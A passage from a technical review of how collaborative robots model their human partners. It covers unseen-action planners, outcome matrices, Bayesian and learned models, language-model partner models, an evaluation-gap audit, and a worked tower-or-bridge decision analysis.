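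In their main example, a red cube is on the main table and a white cube is on another. The two cubes have to go into different boxes. The person walks off to fetch the white cube, and meanwhile the robot puts the red one in box 1. By the time the person has picked up the white cube, they can imagine four situations:

- The red cube is still on the table.
- The robot is holding it.
- It is in box 1.
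- It is in box 2.

When the person returns, they can see that the red cube is neither on the table nor in the robot's hand, so it must be in box 1 or box 2. If the boxes are transparent, the person can see which one holds it. If the boxes are opaque, the planner has the robot say that box 2 is empty or wait for the person to ask. With a third cube from the main table, the robot can instead hold that cube until the person returns, then put it in box 1 in front of them, which shows where the red cube went.

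The planner stores all this as a tree that branches wherever the person has a choice, and each point in the tree includes the situations that the person still considers possible. The search grows roughly as b · m^K, where b is the number of choices open to the person, m is the number open to the robot at each step, and K is the maximum number of actions the robot can take unseen. If the robot has three choices per step, two unseen actions give 9 possible sequences and six give 729. Planning took 9 to 14 seconds with two cubes. With three cubes, it took 10 to 16 minutes when K was 2 and about three hours when K was 4, so a robot would have to prepare such plans in advance.

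Shekhar and colleagues tested the planner on computed examples, without people. They also assume that the person is right about what the robot can do and what its task is, although people often overestimate robots. LAAS-CNRS, the Toulouse laboratory where this work began, lists among its publications a June 2026 planner by Gabriele Sartor and Rachid Alami that adds the partners' expectations.

A simpler failure, and the most likely one in use, is that the robot misjudges whether its partner is paying attention. The planner counts an action as seen only if both partners are at the same table and attending to it. If the person was looking at their phone but the robot's software recorded them as watching, the robot will stay silent even though the person needs to be told what happened.

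### Outcome matrices

In 2009, Wagner, in *Creating and Using Matrix Representations of Social Interaction*, proposed a much simpler representation, borrowed from social psychology and game theory. An outcome matrix lists the robot's possible actions along one side and the partner's along the other. Each cell gives the payoff to both. In this invented example, the robot's payoff comes first:

| | Person takes a cube | Person takes the long block |
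|---|---|---|
| Robot takes a cube | 2, 1 | 5, 6 |
| Robot takes the long block | 6, 4 | 0, 0 |

A robot that aims for its own highest payoff, 6, takes the long block. One that aims for the person's highest payoff takes a cube, and so does one that aims for the highest combined payoff, 11. The selfish rule is risky because if the person follows it too, both reach for the long block and neither gets anything.

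The robot has to learn these numbers. Wagner's robot starts by assuming that a new partner shares its actions and preferences. After each encounter, it compares the action and payoffs it predicted with what happened, and corrects its model. In a demonstration, a robot first went to look at disaster victims because it assumed that a firefighter would too. The firefighter preferred to contain hazards, so at the next encounter the robot went to the hazard.

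When the robot sees an unfamiliar action, it provisionally assumes that the partner's payoff for it is the same whatever the robot does. This is wrong in the matrix above, where the person gets 6 or 0 for taking the long block depending on the robot's move. In simulations, the robot's model was fully accurate after 20 encounters when payoffs didn't depend on the other partner's action, but it had only 63% to 64% of the partner's payoffs right when they did. The method is therefore weakest when partners depend on each other, which is when they most need to cooperate. Wagner also used scripted partners whose preferences never changed, and the robot asked them what they had done and what payoff they had received.

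A matrix is small, with only 32 numbers when the robot and its partner have four actions each. But it describes a single choice. If the robot had two options at each of ten moves, a matrix for the whole task would need at least 1,024 rows, and it would still leave out what each partner believed. A matrix is more useful as the last step of a decision, after other models have estimated how likely the partner is to choose each column.

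### Latent variables and embeddings

Probabilistic models supply those likelihoods. Most of the partner models covered so far are of this kind, including the two variables in BAIT's driving controller. A Bayesian network, a graph of variables that affect one another's probabilities, can also connect intentions to knowledge. In the network of Devin and colleagues, the context affects which intentions are likely, intentions affect actions, and actions affect what the robot observes. A separate Markov decision process for each intention computes what a rational person would do given their beliefs about the world. If someone looks for the long block in an empty drawer, the network can still treat the search as evidence that they intend to build a bridge.

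In a related 2011 paper, *Accommodating Human Variability in Human-Robot Teams through Theory of Mind*, Hiatt, Harrison and Trafton described a robot that responded to a teammate's unexpected action by simulating several hypothetical models of that person to find the most likely cause. *Toward Integrating Theory of Mind into Adaptive Decision-Making of Social Robots* feeds a probabilistic estimate of what the person believes into a planner for both partners. All these methods can represent uncertainty, which a logical model handles poorly, but a designer still has to choose the variables.

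Learned embeddings, such as the few numbers that represent a partner's strategy in LILI and TALENTS, remove that requirement. They can capture a habit that no designer thought of, but nobody can tell from the numbers whether they have captured an intention. The internal state of Zhang and colleagues' cooking agent, for example, mostly reflected how skilled its partner was. Embeddings are also hard to correct. If a person says "I'm building a bridge", a logical model can add the sentence as a fact and a probabilistic model can treat it as strong evidence, but a network that learned only from movements has no input for it.

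### Language models as partner models

Language models can make use of the sentence, and they can also help a robot find out where its picture of the world differs from the person's. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built such a system for a wheelchair-mounted arm. Suppose the user asks why the arm can't pick up the greenish cup. A language model picks out the action and the object, then searches the robot's own records:

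1. Does the robot know this kind of object at all?
2. Is the action in fact possible already?
3. Has the robot located such an object in the scene?
4. Is the action waiting for some condition, or has the robot never learned it?

The robot explains the first mismatch it finds. If the user then replies, for instance, "But the microwave is open!", the robot corrects its record. Besch and colleagues point out that the robot never needs a full model of the user, because it can infer what the user believes from the question. However, the user has to notice a problem and ask.

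A language model can also misread its user. Jisu Kim and colleagues give an example in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). An assistant that introduces online students to each other recorded Seoul as the home of a student who had written, "I am an AI researcher in Atlanta, but I was born in Seoul." Their design traces such an error back to the sentence that caused it, corrects the record and tells the user what changed.

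Neither system predicts what a person will do next. In *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior*, Shaji, Hassan and colleagues (2026) came closer by having language models play a game with people and with each other. The players had to change the colors of boxes to match a pattern, and each had a tool that the other lacked. Other language models searched records of the games for five behaviors, including taking the partner's perspective and planning around the partner. They found these behaviors consistently, though the frequency varied by model. Their agreement with human annotators ranged from fair to substantial. Human players described the collaboration positively but wanted faster responses.

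An agent that writes "my partner probably needs the axe" is reasoning about its partner, but it may be wrong. Shaji and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which language models passed tests about false beliefs, then failed when researchers changed trivial details. Those studies are too old to be strong evidence about today's models. Checking whether a current model predicts people correctly requires comparing its predictions with what people do.

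### Whether good predictors make good partners

Researchers rarely make that comparison. In *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, Jiang and Wang (2026) examined 113 works from 1999 to 2026. They looked for experiments in which the system or the experimenter chose an action, a real person responded, and the researchers scored a forecast of that response that took the action into account.

| What the main evaluation tested | Works |
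|---|---|
| Whether the system achieved its objective | 40 |
| What followed actions in recorded data | 32 |
| What another agent currently thinks or feels | 25 |
| How a person responded to a chosen action | 9 |

The other seven works had no evaluation in these categories. Of the nine that measured a response to a chosen action, only two also scored a suitable forecast, one in a tutoring game and one about trust in a robot. Jiang and Wang checked every experiment in the 25 works on language models and found that none met all three conditions.

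The first condition matters because recorded behavior can mislead. Suppose half of all builders want a bridge. If someone slides the long block towards them, 90% of those who want a bridge take it, compared with 10% of the others. In the recordings, experienced helpers could usually tell who wanted a bridge, so they slid the block to 90% of the bridge builders and 10% of the rest. People who were offered the block took it 82% of the time. If a robot learned this figure and slid the block to everyone, only 50% would take it. The recorded figure is higher because the helpers mostly offered the block to people who already wanted a bridge.

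A forecast of the partner's actions also has to depend on what the robot does. Jiang and Wang note that Carroll and colleagues' human model predicted people's actions in new data with some success, but used only the state of the game. That evaluation therefore didn't test how people would respond to a move the robot was considering.

Accurate forecasts don't guarantee good decisions. In Mandel and colleagues' 2014 tutoring study, a model got better at predicting new learners, but the teaching policy chosen with it earned less reward. Milli and Dragan found something similar for inferring goals. A robot can also cooperate well by following a simple rule, without an explicit forecast. Prediction and cooperation therefore need separate tests.

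The works covered by the audit didn't test how well language models predict people, so the audit doesn't show that the models do this badly. It may have missed relevant studies, because both suitable ones turned up only in a late, targeted search. A second reader repeated the decisive classifications without seeing the first reader's, and the two agreed on nearly all of them.

Jiang and Wang propose an experiment with a negotiation assistant that could also be run at the block table. Before its turn, the robot records how likely it thinks the person is to take the lead if it slides the long block forward and if it keeps still. It then picks one of the two moves at random. Researchers score the forecast for that move by its squared error, so a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the person leads and 0.64 if they don't. The robot's forecasts have to beat two simpler ones, one that ignores the robot's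 move and one that ignores everything except the move. This would test the robot's predictions, but to test the cooperation, researchers would still have to let the robot act on its forecasts and measure how well the pair did.

### A tower-or-bridge decision

An invented decision shows how the models fit together. The robot believes with probability 0.6 that the person wants a tower, and otherwise a bridge. It can do one of two things:

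- **FINISH TOWER** uses the long block as a footing and completes a tower. This is worth 10 if the person wants a tower and 0 if they want a bridge, and it rules the bridge out.
- **PREPARE** places a cube that is useful for either structure and leaves the long block free. This is worth 7 if the person then takes the lead and 4 if they wait for the robot, whichever structure they want.

A robot that expects the person to lead and treats the most likely goal as certain values finishing the tower at 10 and preparing at 7, so it finishes. If it instead keeps its probabilities for both goals, finishing is worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6, so it prepares.

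The robot can also model how the person will respond. If the person is as likely to wait as to lead, preparing is worth 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 4 = 5.5, so the robot goes back to finishing the tower.

The robot might be able to change that response by drawing back its arm and turning towards the person. If this cue makes the person more likely to lead, with a probability of 0.8, but the lost time reduces the payoff by 0.6, preparing is worth 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 4 − 0.6 = 5.8, which is still less than 6.

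Finally, the robot can take into account what the person will be able to do afterwards. With two structures still possible, the person has one bit more ability than with one. If the designer values that bit at 0.4, preparing with the cue is worth 6.2, and the robot does it. Without the cue, preparing would be worth 5.9.

| What the robot takes into account | FINISH TOWER | PREPARE |
|---|---|---|
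| The likeliest goal, as if certain | **10** | 7 |
| A belief over both goals | 6 | **7** |
| Also an even chance that the person waits | **6** | 5.5 |
| Also the cue | **6** | 5.8 |
| The person's ability, but no cue | **6** | 5.9 |
| The person's ability and the cue | 6 | **6.2** |

Neither the model of influence nor the model of ability has enough effect to change the robot's choice on its own, but together they change it. The choice also switches back and forth as the robot takes more into account, so a designer can't assume that adding one more model brings the robot closer to the right decision.

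### What one bit of ability is worth

The 0.4 is a value judgment. The robot can learn the other numbers from experience, at least in principle, but it can't learn from data on how people build how much of the expected payoff it should give up so that a person keeps a choice.

| Value of one bit | PREPARE without the cue | PREPARE with the cue | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 5.8 | FINISH TOWER (6) |
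| 0.2 | 5.7 | 6.0 | A tie |
| 0.4 | 5.9 | 6.2 | PREPARE with the cue |
| 0.6 | 6.1 | 6.4 | PREPARE with the cue |

For values between 0.2 and 0.5, the robot prepares only if it can use the cue. Above 0.5, preparing is better than finishing even without the cue. Above 4.2, the robot would not finish a tower even if it knew that the person wanted it.

Part of the weight can represent the chance that the person changes their mind, which can be measured. If they have a 20% chance of switching to the other structure, the probability that they end up wanting a tower falls to 0.56 and finishing is worth 5.6. Preparing with the cue is worth 5.8, so it beats finishing even without a bonus. Preparing without the cue is worth only 5.5, so it does not. A weight of 0.4 therefore has the same effect here as a 20% chance of a change of mind. A designer who only cares about changes of mind should estimate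 that chance and leave out the bonus, because including both would count the same thing twice. A designer who thinks people should keep the choice even if they never use it needs a weight, and should ask the people affected what it should be.

### Errors that pass from one model to the next

The final choice wins by only 0.2 points, so small errors can reverse it. Changing one number at a time and leaving the rest as they are gives these limits:

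| Estimate | Value used | The robot finishes the tower instead if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the person wants a tower | 0.6 | Above 0.62 |
| Probability that they lead after the cue | 0.8 | Below 0.73 |
| Cost of the cue | 0.6 | Above 0.8 |
| Value of one bit | 0.4 | Below 0.2 |

This also shows how a more accurate forecast can lead to a worse decision. Suppose the true chance of the person leading after the cue is 0.8, and one model estimates 0.72 while another estimates 0.95. The estimate of 0.72 is closer, but it falls below the limit of 0.73, so the robot wrongly finishes the tower. The other estimate leads to the right choice. Researchers who compared the models only by accuracy would pick the wrong one for this decision.

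Errors also spread because one model's output is another's input. Suppose the robot started with even odds between a tower and a bridge, then raised the probability of a tower to 0.6 because the person had left the long block alone. It assumed that someone who wanted a tower would leave the block alone with probability 0.9, and someone who wanted a bridge with probability 0.6. But the robot's arm was hiding the block. A person who can't see the block will leave it alone whatever they want to build, so the probability should have stayed at 0.5, which makes finishing worth only 5.

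The same oversight affects the response model, because someone who can't see the long block is also less likely to take the lead. If the chance of their taking the lead is really 0.2, preparing without a cue is worth 4.6, and a robot that corrected both numbers would still choose to finish the tower. But if the robot moved its arm and pointed at the block, and this raised the chance to 0.8 with the same penalty as before, preparing would be worth 5.8 and would easily beat finishing the tower with no bonus for ability. Modelling what the person can see changes the decision more than adjusting the weight anywhere between 0 and 0.6.

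Passing on a guess as a fact makes such errors harder to find. Gomez and colleagues' robot records very probable outcomes as certain. In their simulations it recognized objects correctly 90% of the time. If errors are independent, it will get five recognitions in a row right only 59% of the time, though it records all five as certain. The robot can revise a record when a later observation contradicts it. This works well for a misplaced book, but with the long block the contradiction may come after the tower is finished.

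If the robot can ask which structure the person wants, the narrow margins matter much less. A reliable answer would let it finish the tower in six cases out of ten and otherwise prepare with the cue, for an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5.8 = 8.3 points. Asking would then be the best choice as long as the penalty for it was less than about 2.1 points. Asking wouldn't help with a person who hasn't decided, and for them the value of keeping both structures possible matters most.

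### Fitting the calculation into the time available

The example has two goals, two responses and three plans, counting the cue as part of a plan, so the robot must consider twelve cases. A kitchen robot with 30 recipes, five strategies, eight possible states of the person's knowledge and 100 candidate plans would have to consider 120,000, even looking only one move ahead.

Treating goals, strategies and knowledge as independent would reduce their 1,200 combinations to 43 probabilities, but the robot would then miss the connection in the hidden-block case, where one fact about what the person could see changed both the likely goal and the likely response. It is better to keep the links that could change the robot's decision and drop the others.

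Gomez and colleagues save time by restricting detailed planning to objects relevant to the current action and goal. In a simulation with three objects and four rooms, detailed reasoning took 55 times as long without this restriction. With four objects and five rooms, the robot never reached its goal without the restriction. The method is risky when the robot is unsure what its partner wants, because what counts as relevant depends on the goal. A robot that had settled on the tower would leave the bridge out of its detailed plans, so it would not notice when its next action would rule out the bridge.

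The models can also run at different speeds. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes GR00T N1, a control system for humanoid robots in which one module interprets images and language 10 times a second and another produces movements 120 times a second, so the robot makes about twelve movement updates for each interpretation. A partner model that searches through plans would update more slowly still, and the person might reach for the long block between two updates. The fast part of the system therefore needs a simple rule for such cases, such as stopping the arm whenever the person's hand moves towards the block the robot is reaching for.
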